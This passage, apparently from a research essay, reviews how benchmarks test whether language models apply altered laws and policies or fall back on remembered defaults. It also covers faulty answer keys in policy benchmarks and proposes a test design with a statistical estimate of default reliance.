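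We would expect this both from models that fall back on the old law and from models that never saw the new one, so it matters a lot whether the models had the revised text. The data files that a user named triangularPeach posted on the sharing site Hugging Face include an original and a revised set of articles for each type of revision, along with a training set. Their description doesn't specify which articles each model received during the test. A predictor that learned only from cases decided under the old law, and that takes only the facts as input, couldn't respond to an amendment, so its failures would be no evidence about whether models read the law.

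The large language models probably had the revised articles, at least in the tests that changed the prison sentence, because they adapted to those changes. One type of revision is labelled "term_up", presumably because it raises the prison term. A model can't adapt to a rise in the maximum from three years to ten unless something in its input reveals it.

If so, their failures on scope and conditions need another explanation, which may be keyword matching. Han and colleagues also compared explicit revisions with implicit ones that changed the law through rewording. An explicit revision of the invented article might add "including contractors", while an implicit one might replace "employee" with "anyone who works for the company". Every model did better on the explicit revisions, which Han and colleagues take as a sign that models match keywords instead of understanding the provision.

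A default alone can't easily explain that difference, because the old article is the same in both comparisons and a model that simply repeated it would fail equally often on both. Either the implicit wording was harder to understand, or an explicit change makes a model more likely to detect that its default no longer holds. Both would be a problem in policy tests, where changes are often a single word or number in the middle of a long clause.

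Sentence changes may also have been easier because they need less reasoning. The model can carry a longer term in the article almost directly into its prediction. But it has to compare an added condition with the facts, and find that they don't meet it, to conclude that the condition excludes the cashier. Sun and colleagues found a similar split between copying text that contradicts a model's belief and choosing an answer based on that text.

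*LawShift* also sometimes changes the facts of a case along with the law. A model passes these tests by giving the expected output for the edited facts, so it can fail because the new facts are harder to interpret. Using the same facts under both versions of a rule would avoid this.

### Changing the rule and changing the facts

*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for environmental inspectors, contains 2,521 test items collected from real Chinese enforcement files, such as complaints, inspection records and penalty decisions. In its task on legal change, the model gets the same facts twice, once with the original provision and once with a version that GPT-5.5 altered. Each version has its own reference answer.

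Suppose a rule limits a pollutant in wastewater to 50 milligrams per liter, an altered version raises the limit to 80, and a factory's wastewater contains 60. The factory has broken the original rule but not the altered one. A model answers once under each version, so its two answers can combine in four ways.

| Under the 50 limit | Under the 80 limit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | No violation | The model used both limits |
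| Violation | Violation | It kept the original limit, or it tends to find violations |
| No violation | No violation | It tends to clear factories, or it assumed a higher limit |
| No violation | Violation | It misread the comparison, or it guessed |

The pair separates the second and fourth rows, which call for very different explanations. A score for the altered provisions alone would group them together.

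The result in the second row could still mean either that the model is applying the original limit or that it always finds violations. GPT-3's tendency to answer yes shows that the latter is realistic. A tester can distinguish the two by also lowering the limit. If the wastewater contains 40 milligrams and the limit falls from 50 to 30, a model that applies the original limit will wrongly clear the factory, while a model that always finds violations will be right.

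The overall score in *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* would barely drop if a model ignored changes to the law. Yang and colleagues average the task scores within each of three stages of enforcement and then average the stages. If the last stage contains five of the benchmark's 14 tasks, its legal-change task makes up a fifteenth of the overall score. A model that got every original provision right and ignored every alteration would lose about half of that, or roughly three points out of 100. Yang and colleagues find that models generally do well on tasks with explicit facts and clear rules but are unreliable at linking evidence and spotting contradictions. That is consistent with models handling altered limits well, but an average over so many kinds of work can't establish it.

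Researchers can also test whether a model responds to what matters by keeping the law fixed and changing the case. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) built 8,000 short criminal cases for this purpose in *Which Changes Matter?*. Some edits should change the result, such as moving the stolen amount across a threshold or making an intentional act negligent. Others should not, such as changing the defendant's gender, paraphrasing the case, or adding an irrelevant expert's opinion.

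They measure the two with separate scores. If f(x) is the model's answer to the original case and f(τ(x)) is its answer after an edit τ, then

Invariance = the share of should-not-change edits with f(τ(x)) = f(x)

Change alignment = the share of should-change edits with f(τ(x)) ≠ f(x)

Neither invariance nor change alignment means much alone. A model that gives the same answer to everything has perfect invariance and zero change alignment. Change alignment also gives credit for any new answer, even a wrong one. If a theft becomes a robbery after the edit and the model switches its answer from theft to fraud, it still gets credit. Chen, Cai and colleagues therefore also check whether the model named the correct statute.

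They found that existing legal models often confused related offenses and reacted to details that should have made no difference. Their system, LexGuard, did better. It has one language model agent argue for the prosecution and another for the defense, each extracting facts and proposing statutes. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, then determines which statutes apply. LexGuard normally runs on GPT-5.2, and the comparison included GPT-5.2 by itself, so the improvement comes from the added agents and solver. A good part of GPT-5.2's trouble on these cases must therefore have been with sorting facts and applying conditions.

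These edits changed the facts and left the statutes as they were, so they don't measure reliance on a default. A model that remembers the real threshold for theft can respond correctly when the stolen amount crosses it, without reading the text. In policy terms, every one of these edits produces an agreeing case, like moving a purchase from 20 to 38 days ago under the usual 30-day window.

Editing the facts is a good control for the same reason. Suppose an agent under a 30-day policy correctly switches from paying to refusing when the purchase gets older. It can evidently count the days and compare them with a limit. If it still refuses the customer whose purchase is 38 days old after the limit moves to 45, poor arithmetic is an unlikely reason, and either it missed the change or it kept using the old number.

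### Models that prefer the old law, and models that prefer the new

Sometimes a model applies the old law because it has never encountered the new one. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) covers amendments that legislatures passed after the models' training ended. Without the new text or any way to look it up, the models seldom expressed doubt and mostly applied the replaced provisions. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome about 40 percent of the time, but its legal reasoning was never correct.

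The paper attributes the 40 percent to questions with only two possible answers, which a model can get right by luck. Some of it could also come from cases where the old and new provisions lead to the same outcome. Anyone who graded only the outcomes would have credited the model with knowing laws it had never seen. The study confirms that models have strong default assumptions about statutes, but it doesn't show that these assumptions persist when the new text is in the prompt, as it is in a policy test.

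Models can also do badly on an amendment old enough to have been in their training data. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) gave three chatbots 60 cases on Indian contract law. In two categories about long-settled principles, they scored between 80 and 100 percent. On ten cases about a 2018 amendment and related court decisions, ChatGPT scored 70 percent, Perplexity 60 and Meta AI 50. The paper suggests that the large amount of older precedent biases models toward the old rule, but acknowledges that the experiment can't establish the cause. With only ten cases, a chatbot that is right 80 percent of the time in general would still score 70 percent or lower about a third of the time.

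A much larger study found the opposite preference. China's Civil Code took effect in 2021 and replaced several earlier statutes, including the Contract Law and the Property Law. Courts generally apply the law in force when the events happened, so a dispute decided in 2023 over a guarantee given in 2016 may still fall under the old law. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 judgments from 2022 to 2024, half decided under the old statutes and half under the Code. In their benchmark, TALD-Bench, a model is given the facts and the plaintiff's claims and must name the provisions that apply, in the right version.

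On a scale from 0 to 1, all nine models scored above 0.70 on the new-law cases and below 0.25 on the old-law cases. A model that always cited the Civil Code would show much the same gap.

Huang and colleagues also found that between 69 and 94 percent of each model's errors, weighted by the number of laws a case required, came from citing the Civil Code where the earlier version governed. The reverse mistake made up at most 14 percent. In the rest, the model missed the required law in every version. So the models had usually found the right legal issue but cited the wrong version of the rule.

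Lack of knowledge doesn't explain this very well. When Huang and colleagues showed the models a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or from an earlier statute, the models were right 88 to 100 percent of the time. The models also scored above 80 percent on 16 questions about which version applies under stated conditions. Weak reasoning doesn't explain it well either. Across models and settings, scores on three well-known reasoning tests barely correlated with scores on the old-law cases (rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.19). For one small model, switching on step-by-step reasoning made performance far worse.

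A hint about temporal law, meaning the rules on which version governs, usually helped. The table shows scores on old-law cases.

| Model and setting | No hint | Weaker of two hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 0.29 | 0.26 |

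In models that Huang and colleagues could run themselves, the hint also made the model less certain at the points where it chose a version of the law. They think the hint may prompt models to reconsider a choice they would otherwise make automatically. It should have helped much less if the models had been unable to work out the answer. But even with the hint, scores on old-law cases stay well below those on new-law cases, so some old-law cases are probably harder to solve. A model has to decide which event determines the version that applies, and some exceptions apply the new law to earlier events.

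TALD-Bench provides the clearest evidence in this group that a default causes errors, but the default is about which law to use, which is a different task from applying a given rule. In a policy benchmark, the model is normally given one document and told that it is in force, so it does not have to make the choice that these models got wrong.

A policy with a transition rule combines the two tasks. Suppose the shop's 45-day window covers only purchases made from March 1 onward, and a customer who bought a kettle on February 20 asks for a refund on March 30. The old 30-day limit still applies, and 38 days have passed, so the agent should refuse. An agent that prefers the newest rule would give the refund. The same preference would help in the two HANDBOOK.md tasks that include an outdated copy of the handbook.

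### When the wrong answer is the old answer

Huang and colleagues could link errors to a default because they recorded which wrong law each model had cited. In *LawShift*, the pass rate doesn't show whether a model that fails after an amendment repeated its prediction under the original article or predicted something that fits neither version. Only a repeated prediction suggests reliance on the old law. Even then, the model may have overlooked the change, as the better results for explicit wording suggest.

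GPT-3's errors on made-up statutes were ordinary mistakes in reading and reasoning, as were most of the confusions between related offenses that Chen, Cai and colleagues found. The models in *Asking For An Old Friend* relied on old law because they had nothing else to rely on. Whether old law explains the errors in *LawShift* is still unclear, but its data would make this fairly easy to check. Researchers could give a language model each case with the original article and then with the revised one, and count how often a wrong prediction under the revised article matches the earlier prediction. They would also need a comparison, since a model that barely reads any statute would repeat its predictions too. They could get one by making the same edits to articles written in invented terms, for which the model has no old law to repeat.

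## Whether the altered documents and their answer keys are sound

A model can find an altered rule, apply it correctly and still be marked wrong if the document contradicts itself or the answer key is wrong. Test makers can introduce either fault when they alter a document, and readers can't detect it from the score alone.

### A threshold that appears twice

Suppose the shop's policy gives the refund window in section 4 and again in a table of deadlines at the back. A test maker changes section 4 from 30 to 45 days and forgets the table. The answer key follows section 4, so the customer with the 38-day-old purchase should get a refund.

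One agent reads section 4 and pays. Another reads section 4 and the table, decides that the table governs deadlines, and refuses. A third notices the contradiction and asks a supervisor. All three responses are defensible, but only the first gets credit.

The fault is especially harmful in a test of reading because the table still contains the old number. If that number is also the model's default, an agent that carefully follows the table gives the same wrong answer as one that never opened the policy. The fault affects only the cases that can distinguish reading from assuming, because the old and new numbers give different answers only on days 31 to 45.

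The old number can also remain elsewhere, such as in a worked example, the answer key, or a refund tool that still rejects any purchase older than 30 days.

### Wrong keys and faulty scorers

Three audits from 2026 looked for faults in existing policy benchmarks. None of those benchmarks appears to use altered versions of a base document, so the audits are only indirect evidence about altered documents.

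*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) is the broadest audit, covering RuleArena, OpenExempt, LegalBench's SARA tax questions, DeonticBench, ConditionalQA, ShARC, PolicyGuardBench, WorkArena++ and TheAgentCompany. Xiao and Cai compared answer keys with the source rules, ran the programs that produce the keys, and gave the scorers invented answers. For three benchmarks, they then corrected the key or the scorer and rescored existing answers from three models.

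| Fault corrected | Haiku 5.5 | GPT6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RuleArena* tax: key skipped a step (300 cases) | 209 → 224 right | 241 → 261 right | 195 → 220 right |
| LegalBench SARA: scorer misread amounts (96 cases) | 8 → 91 right | 9 → 87 right | 8 → 88 right |
| ConditionalQA: scorer ignored missing answers (285 questions) | 58.6% → 58.6% | 52.3% → 47.9% | 58.0% → 47.2% |

On the tax form in *RuleArena*, taxpayers must enter zero if a certain line comes out negative, but the program that produced the answer key kept the negative number. As a result, the key showed a $387 refund in one case when the taxpayer owed $703. Correcting this error changed 27 of the 300 answers and cut Haiku's lead over Gemma from 14 cases to 4.

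The SARA scorer deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. This error made models that were right about 90% of the time appear to be right less than 10% of the time.

These corrections don't establish a general error rate, because Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks whose materials they could inspect and checked only selected cases for many of the faults. One of their complete counts is for PolicyGuardBench, where 780 of 59,997 records (1.3 percent) belong to groups in which identical questions have opposite answers. That count doesn't include wrong answers to questions that appear only once.

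Altering a document could easily cause several of the individual faults. In a WorkArena++ scheduling task, the written rule allows at most one hour between requests, but the grader allows 24 because it applies the one-hour limit only to tasks labeled "tight", and this one is labeled "tight priority". In a basketball case from *RuleArena*, Team Q breaks the salary rule, but the answer key lists Team H as the violator, and Team H isn't in the case. Neighboring cases have a Team H, so someone probably renamed the team in the text but not in the key.

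One LegalBench question has a different fault, which favors models that remember the tax code. It asks whether a taxpayer owes $24,056 under a section of the code, but the excerpt in the prompt ends just before the tax rates. A model can work out the amount only if it remembers the rates. Altering the rates wouldn't fix this if the excerpt still left them out.

Xiao and Cai describe a case outside the nine benchmarks where the rule changed but the answer key didn't. SOP-Bench has 200 decisions about abuse of a referral program, and the original rule contradicted nine of the stored answers and left two tied. The maintainers rewrote the rule to put account closures first, and all 200 answers then matched, but scores from before and after the change measure how well models follow different policies.

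### Policies with more than one defensible answer

Sometimes the answer key is a reasonable reading of the policy but not the only one. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) calls such a passage in the policy a loophole, and distinguishes it from a key that no reading of the policy supports. An unsupported key needs to be corrected, while a loophole requires either a clearer policy or a key that accepts several answers.

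Cao audited the airline and shop policies in *τ²-Bench* by reading every clause for gaps and then checking tasks that models had failed. The airline forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets those passengers change cabin, and the policy leaves unclear whether a passenger can upgrade first and then change the flight.

The audit found 17 loopholes, which affected seven of the 50 airline tasks and none of the 114 shop tasks. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 together passed 37 percent of their runs on those seven tasks and 51 percent on the other airline tasks. Excluding those seven tasks raised GPT-5's score from 60.0 to 64.5 percent and the other two models' scores by less than one percentage point.

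Part of the 14-point difference comes from how Cao chose the tasks. A task counted as affected only if a model had failed it at least once, so tasks that every model always passed went into the other group. The uneven effect on the three models is more interesting, since GPT-5 looked for workarounds most often and lost the most points when the answer key expected something else.

The shop's policy has two loopholes of its own, but its tools block the disputed actions. This could be a problem in a variant of the policy, because tools that enforce the old rule would stop an agent from following the new one.

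A later version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao identified, but did not change the policy text. The agent is now supposed to allow an upgrade followed by a flight change in one revised task and refuse it in another. A test maker who wrote new tasks for that policy would again have to decide whether it allows this.

Other counts of faulty airline tasks are higher than Cao's seven because they include plain errors. On its *Benchmark* page for the original *τ-bench*, Princeton HAL, which ranks AI agents, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous descriptions. Some keys require the agent to cancel flights that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel, as HAL notes in describing a cleaned set of 26 tasks.

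GPT-4o scored lower on the airline tasks when Yao and colleagues removed the policy. Both runs used the same answer keys, so the faults in the keys don't explain the drop. They may even have made it smaller, because an agent that hasn't seen the policy can get credit for matching a key that contradicts it.

Documents based on real policies are likely to contain some loopholes even before they are altered. The return cases in *DRIP-R* are based on ambiguities in Amazon's policy, and when two people marked which outcomes were plausible for ten of these cases, they disagreed substantially.

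Language models can help look for such problems, but so far they give only a rough indication. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had models rate from 1 to 10 how well each task's expected behavior fits the policy. The models rated 975 generated airline and shop tasks and the 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench. The τ³-bench tasks averaged 5.3 from one judge model and 3.8 from another, partly because their answer notes are brief and leave out steps that the policy requires. These ratings aren't error rates, and the researchers didn't correct any tasks and rescore agents.

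To test the ratings, Koren and colleagues swapped the airline and shop policies, and the scores fell sharply. That is the closest any of the three audits came to altered documents, but a whole policy from the wrong industry is much easier to notice than one old number in a table.

Their other measurement may be more useful for choosing which rules to alter. In τ³-bench, only 31 to 46 percent of policy items, depending on the judge, had at least three tasks in which the customer asked for something that broke them. Altering a clause that no task depends on creates no cases that distinguish reading the rule from assuming it.

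### Three bad templates

A mistake in a template appears in every test case made from it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), which tests whether agents ask before acting, gives an example. One of its studies used 12 templates, each with one policy that let the agent act and another that required it to ask first. Pairing each policy with two possible actions made 48 cases, and models from five families tried each case five times.

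Three templates about sending messages omitted the text of the message. An agent with permission to send the message still had good reason to ask, because it had no text to send, but the scoring counted asking as a failure to act. This helped make the models seem much too cautious. They were right in 99.7 percent of the cases where they had to ask, but only 73.5 percent of those where they were free to act.

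Without the three templates, the gap shrank from 22.9 points to 2.0, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.4 to 11.6. (The paper's figures don't quite agree, since 73.5 and 99.7 are 26.2 points apart. The 22.9 may come from slightly different scoring.) Removing one more fragile template reversed the gap, to 99.5 percent when acting and 97.0 percent when asking. The gap came mostly from four templates, though it had looked like a general trait of language models. More runs on the same cases would only have made that trait look better established.

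Pochampally also wrote pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one respect, such as whether the agent could undo an action. A later review found that 13 of 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility changed something else too. Counting only the stakes pairs without this flaw reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's measured response to higher stakes from 41.7 points to 12.0, but increased the responses of two Claude models. Someone who changes a refund window can make the same kind of mistake by also changing whether it starts at purchase or at delivery.

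In a separate study, Pochampally gave three models short, explicit rules and used a program to work out the right decision. The models scored between 97.3 and 100 percent. Those policies had only one or two conditions, so they were far easier than a company handbook. Still, if a model scores low on rules that simple, this result is a reason to check the documents and answer keys before blaming the model.

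### Missing, conflicting and irrelevant text

Some document faults do more harm than others. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) compared several by keeping the same 67 support tickets and changing only the company's documents. A "builder" model reads the documents and writes a support agent, which deals with customers without access to the documents. The benchmark tested seven builders on five versions of the documents.

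Deleting decisive clauses from two rules lowered the share of tickets resolved by a median of 15 points compared with clear and complete documents. This was the largest drop of any change, and far larger than the drop from splitting rules across pages. Adding drafts and archived pages that contradicted the current rules didn't reduce accuracy, and neither did adding dozens of unrelated pages.

One deleted clause named the team responsible for audit log exports. Without it, an agent should have left the team field alone or passed the ticket to a person. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every such ticket by sending it to Eng Platform, a team named only in a note marked as no longer applicable.

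No model has an existing assumption about which team handles audit logs at an invented company, so the wrong answer came from the documents. When the real rule is missing, an agent can apparently treat leftover text from an outdated rule as the rule. Someone who saw only that the agents had followed an outdated rule might have attributed the error to their training.

The finding that contradictions were harmless offers only limited reassurance. Every contradictory page had a date or a label such as "draft", so a builder could tell which rule was current, but the forgotten table in the shop's policy has neither. The researchers also ran each combination only once, on a small set of documents. Outdated text seemed to matter more in the benchmark's simulated airline, which has over 10,000 documents. Among tickets for which the agent had every rule it needed, the success rate fell from about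 70 percent to about a third when the agent also had six or more outdated versions. The two rates come from different tickets, so some of the drop may have other causes.

Devanathan and colleagues made four checks before release:

1. Every rule appears word for word in the documents meant to contain it.
2. A script that follows the rules can resolve every ticket.
3. People reviewing the tickets blind agree that the materials lead to a single outcome.
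4. The grader rejects a result when someone deliberately changes part of it.

The shop's faulty policy would pass all of these except perhaps the third. The 45-day sentence is in section 4, a script using the intended rule would pay the 38-day customer, and the grader would reject a refusal. Only someone who read the whole document could find the table.

### Checking the answers with a solver

A test maker can avoid many wrong keys by writing the rules in a formal language and having a program work out the answers. If d is the number of days since purchase, the shop's altered rule is

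refund if and only if 0 ≤ d ≤ 45

Changing 45 to another number updates the answer for every customer at once, so no old answer stays in the key by accident.

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal version of the rules to check an answer key for longer tasks. It starts from an existing manual, such as one for buying office equipment. A language model picks a passage and invents a task, perhaps an employee's request for a monitor that is in stock. The model then writes checks on the agent's actions, for example that the agent must look at the inventory before it assigns a warehouse worker and must not order a new monitor.

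Separately, the language model turns the same passage into a formal description of what each action requires and what it changes. The Z3 solver then compares this description with the checks. It searches for a sequence of actions that passes every check but breaks the formal rules, which would suggest that the checks are too lenient. It also searches for a sequence that the formal rules allow but exactly one check rejects, which would suggest that this check is too strict. The language model repairs whichever seems wrong, the checks or the formal description, for up to five rounds.

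Of 703 generated cases, 285 remained after this process and a final inspection. The share kept was 71 percent for the airline policy from *τ²-Bench* but 26 percent for a cabin safety manual more than ten times as long. The final set may therefore favor rules that are easy to formalize. None of the manuals was an altered version of another.

The solver can't check whether the formal rules mean the same as the prose. Suppose the manual counts 45 days from purchase, but the language model writes both the checks and the formal rules to count from delivery. The two agree, so the case passes with a wrong answer key. Anand and colleagues found no such shared misreading when they inspected the accepted cases, but they used GPT-5.4 for both versions, so the two aren't fully independent. They also searched only sequences of up to 16 actions, about half the length of an average run in HANDBOOK.md.

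A solver could find the mistake in the shop's policy if the test maker translated both section 4 and the table. It would check whether the two give different answers for any purchase, and would return a number of days between 31 and 45 as an example. If the test maker translated only section 4, the solver would find nothing wrong.

A faulty formal version of the rules can give the right answers until someone alters the rules. In one DeonticBench tax case that Xiao and Cai examined, Alice should get a $2,000 exemption for herself and another for her father, Bob, for a total of $4,000. The reference program reaches the same total by counting Bob twice and leaving Alice out. If a variant raised the taxpayer's own exemption to $3,000, the correct total would be $5,000, but the program would still produce $4,000, and a model that followed the new rule would be marked wrong.

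## A test design that separates reading from assumption

To find out whether an agent reads a policy or assumes its contents, a tester can run the same cases under several versions of the document that differ in one respect at a time. Most parts of this design come from published experiments, but no policy benchmark seems to combine them.

### Five conditions, one set of cases

The tester first finds out what the model assumes by having it decide on refunds for purchases of many ages, with no policy in the prompt. The age at which it stops granting refunds is its default. Suppose this is 30 days, as in the shop's base document. The tester then writes a looser variant with a 45-day window and a stricter one with a 15-day window, and picks four customers.

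| Days since purchase | 15-day window | 30-day window | 45-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | refund | refund | refund |
| 22 | no refund | refund | refund |
| 38 | no refund | no refund | refund |
| 52 | no refund | no refund | no refund |

If a model assumes a 30-day limit, only two cases can show whether it is reading the document or relying on that assumption. One is the 38-day purchase under the looser variant, which is within the document's limit but past the assumed one. The other is the 22-day purchase under the stricter variant, which is past the document's limit but within the assumed one. In all the other cases, both limits give the same answer.

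The design needs two more documents. The first rewords the base document but keeps its 30-day window. The second is an invented policy that applies the same dates and limits to something no real shop offers, such as exchanging a fictional museum's "brass vouchers" up to 45 days after the museum stamps them. The tester should also run the voucher cases with no document. If the agent still stops at 30 days, it is applying the 30-day limit it assumes for refunds to vouchers, and the invented policy needs a less familiar subject.

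| Comparison | What a gap suggests |
|---|---|
| Base document and no document | The document told the model something it didn't assume |
| Base document and reworded base document | Wording alone changes some answers |
| Agreeing and discriminating cases under a variant | The model falls back on its default |
| Variant and invented policy | The trouble is specific to a rule the model has expectations about |
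| Looser and stricter variants | The model leans toward paying or toward refusing |

The test needs more than one altered threshold, because variants differ in difficulty. A tester could take ten thresholds from a handbook and move each up once and down once, which gives 20 variants. Ten discriminating and ten agreeing cases per variant make 200 of each kind. Running all 400 under the five conditions takes 2,000 runs per model.

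### Estimating how often the default decides

Let r be the share of answers that come from the written rule and d the share that come from the default. The remaining share, 1 − r − d, comes from neither. We assume for now that these remaining answers are always wrong and that all three shares are the same in agreeing and discriminating cases.

The default gives right answers only in agreeing cases, so

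accuracy on agreeing cases = r + d

accuracy on discriminating cases = r

and subtracting one from the other gives d. If a share q of all cases discriminate, overall accuracy is r + (1 − q)d.

Two models can have similar overall scores but very different values of d. The example below compares two invented models on a test in which 25 percent of the cases discriminate.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
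| From the written rule (r) | 60% | 78% |
| From the default (d) | 30% | 6% |
| Other errors | 10% | 16% |
| Accuracy on agreeing cases | 90% | 84% |
| Accuracy on discriminating cases | 60% | 78% |
| Overall accuracy | 82.5% | 82.5% |

A shop with an ordinary 30-day window would do better with Model A, and a shop that has just changed its window would probably do better with Model B.

With n cases of each kind, and accuracies a on agreeing and b on discriminating cases, the standard error of d is

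√(a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n)

For Model A, with 200 cases of each kind, the standard error of d is √(0.00045 + 0.0012), or about 0.04, so the 95 percent interval for d runs from about 22 to 38 percent. Model B's standard error is about the same, so its d of 6 percent is indistinguishable from zero. The tester would need about 670 cases of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting a d of that size.

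An even split between the two kinds of case gives a more precise estimate than the 25 percent mix, with which 400 cases would include only 100 discriminating ones and Model A's standard error would rise to 0.05. The formula treats every case as independent, but cases from the same variant share its difficulty. It is therefore safer to calculate d for each of the 20 variants and estimate the standard error from the spread of those 20 values.

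The Stroop task, an old psychological test, offers a check on the subtraction. People see the name of one color printed in another and have to name the color of the ink. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open-weight models a text version in which a label replaced the ink. The models averaged 92.6 percent correct when the word and the label matched and 55.5 percent when they conflicted, so subtraction puts d at 37.1 percent. That almost equals the 37.6 percent of conflicting items on which the models answered with the word itself. Other errors were about equally common in both conditions, at roughly 7 percent, as the method assumes.

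That is encouraging, though these are averages over 54 models, and naming a color is much simpler than applying a policy. The effect was also far smaller in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, which gave the word only about 9 points more often than people did.

### When discriminating cases are harder

Agreeing cases can lie much further from a threshold than discriminating ones. Suppose a model with no default gets 98 percent of cases right far from a threshold, but only 90 percent near one because it miscounts more often there. If all the agreeing cases are far from the threshold and all the discriminating ones are near it, the subtraction gives a d of 8 percent even though the model has no default.

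People find close numbers harder to compare, but whether models do is unclear. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3 for this effect, but the model's confidence in its answers to direct comparisons was too high for an effect to show. In *Number Cookbook* (2024), models were better at picking the larger of two integers when both had the same length and shared their first digits, perhaps because the digits of such numbers line up. Small mistakes in counting days are a more likely problem than difficulty comparing close numbers.

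The four customers already allow for this. The 38-day and 52-day purchases are each seven days from the 45-day limit, as the 8-day and 22-day purchases are from the 15-day limit. Under the base document, the 22-day and 38-day purchases are each eight days from the 30-day limit, so the tester can also compare each discriminating case with the same customer under the original rule. Giving the number of days instead of two dates in half of the cases would show how much of the difficulty comes from counting days.

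A small sample of near-threshold cases gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of eligibility rules, usefully reports these cases separately, but its section on English-language requirements includes only seven of them out of 43 cases. A system could get all seven right with a true success rate as low as about 65 percent.

How a number is written may also affect the results. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) found that models' judgments of how similar two numbers are depend on both the numbers' values and how alike they look as strings. A model might therefore miss a change as large as 30 to 300 because the strings look alike, rather than because it assumes a default. A tester should use such pairs only to study this effect.

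Large numbers are another possible cause. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), which re-examines a test built from altered mathematics problems, adds up the base-10 logarithms of all the integers in a question, then checks whether the alterations still have an effect after controlling for this total. The same calculation would work for policy variants.

### When there are only two possible answers

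If the agent can only pay or refuse, every error on a discriminating case looks like the default. Model A gets 40 percent of those cases wrong, but in 10 percent of the cases the error has another cause, so counting every error as a default would overstate d by ten points. Subtracting the error rate on agreeing cases removes those ten points, because the other errors occur there too.

The assumption that other errors always produce wrong answers is doubtful here, because a model that loses track and guesses will be right half the time. Guessing raises both accuracies equally, so it inflates the estimate of r but doesn't change the estimate of d, which is therefore more reliable. For example, Model A's scores of 90 and 60 percent also fit a model that follows the rule in 50 percent of cases, uses its default in 30 percent and guesses in 20 percent.

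A bias toward one answer distorts the results more. Suppose a third model follows the written rule 60 percent of the time, uses its default 10 percent of the time, and otherwise gives customers whatever they ask for.

| Variant | Agreeing case | Discriminating case | Estimate of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 70% (52 days, refuse) | 90% (38 days, pay) | −20% |
| 15 days | 100% (8 days, pay) | 60% (22 days, refuse) | 40% |
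| Average | 85% | 75% | 10% |

Testing only longer windows would show no sign of a default, while testing only shorter ones would give four times the true share. The average is correct because the leaning helps in one direction exactly as much as it hurts in the other.

Moving thresholds also allows a consistency check. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) studies models told to answer a question only if their chance of being right exceeds a stated level. If a model declines a question at one level, it should not answer it at a higher one. Similarly, an agent that refunds a customer under a 30-day window should refund the same customer under a 45-day window. But an agent that ignores the document also passes this check, because its answers never change. The paper likewise calls its own checks necessary but not sufficient.

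The two-answer format can also make defaults indistinguishable from guesses. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) used the flanker task, in which a model must respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore the rest. Models were nearly perfect when all the letters called for the same response, but right only 40 to 60 percent of the time when the letters conflicted. They may have followed the outer letters about half the time, or they may have guessed whenever there was a conflict. If they guessed, the share of guesses differs between agreeing and discriminating cases, and the subtraction wrongly counts the guesses as defaults.

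A question with more possible answers would help. The tester can ask for the last day a customer can return a kettle bought on October 28 for a refund, instead of asking whether the customer gets one. The answer is December 12 under the 45-day rule and November 27 under a 30-day default. An answer of December 11 or 13 suggests a counting mistake. The tester can then count the default answers directly, as Hou and colleagues did with the color words, and compare the count with the subtraction. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) similarly sorted answers by whether they matched the prompt or what the model had learned.

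The drawback is that asking about the last day directs the agent to the deadline clause, which it might otherwise have skipped. So a tester should keep some ordinary refund requests. If the agent could also pass a case to a supervisor, those requests would have three possible answers instead of two.

### The same subtraction in psychology

Psychologists have used a similar method since 1991, when Larry Jacoby introduced the process-dissociation procedure to separate deliberate recollection from an automatic sense of familiarity. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, describes one of the first experiments. Participants read words or solved them as anagrams, then heard a second list. In one test, they had to call a word "old" if it came from any part of the experiment. In the other, they had to call it "old" only if they had heard it.

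In the first test, both recollection and familiarity lead people to call a word they had read "old". In the second test they conflict. Someone who recollects reading the word knows to reject it, while someone who merely finds it familiar may accept it. If R is the probability of recollection, F is the probability of familiarity and the two are independent, then, as Yonelinas and Jacoby (1996), in *Response Bias and the Process-Dissociation Procedure*, write it,

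P("old") in the first test = R + F − RF

P("old") in the second test = F − RF

Subtraction gives R, and dividing the second probability by 1 − R gives F.

Researchers later adapted the method to tasks with two possible answers. In the weapon identification task, people see a face and then have to say whether an object is a gun or a tool. *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets* estimates how far they control their answers and how far an automatic association decides when control fails. In the terms of a policy test, the formulas are

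control = P(right on agreeing cases) − P(wrong on discriminating cases)

automatic = P(wrong on discriminating cases)/(1 − control)

For Model A, control is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and the automatic estimate is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. Control is lower than the r of 0.60 because this method assumes that some right answers are lucky. Treating other errors as guesses also gives 50 percent. When control fails, the model gives the default answer 80 percent of the time and the opposite answer 20 percent of the time, or 40 and 10 percent of all its answers. The difference between these two shares is 30 percentage points, the same as d.

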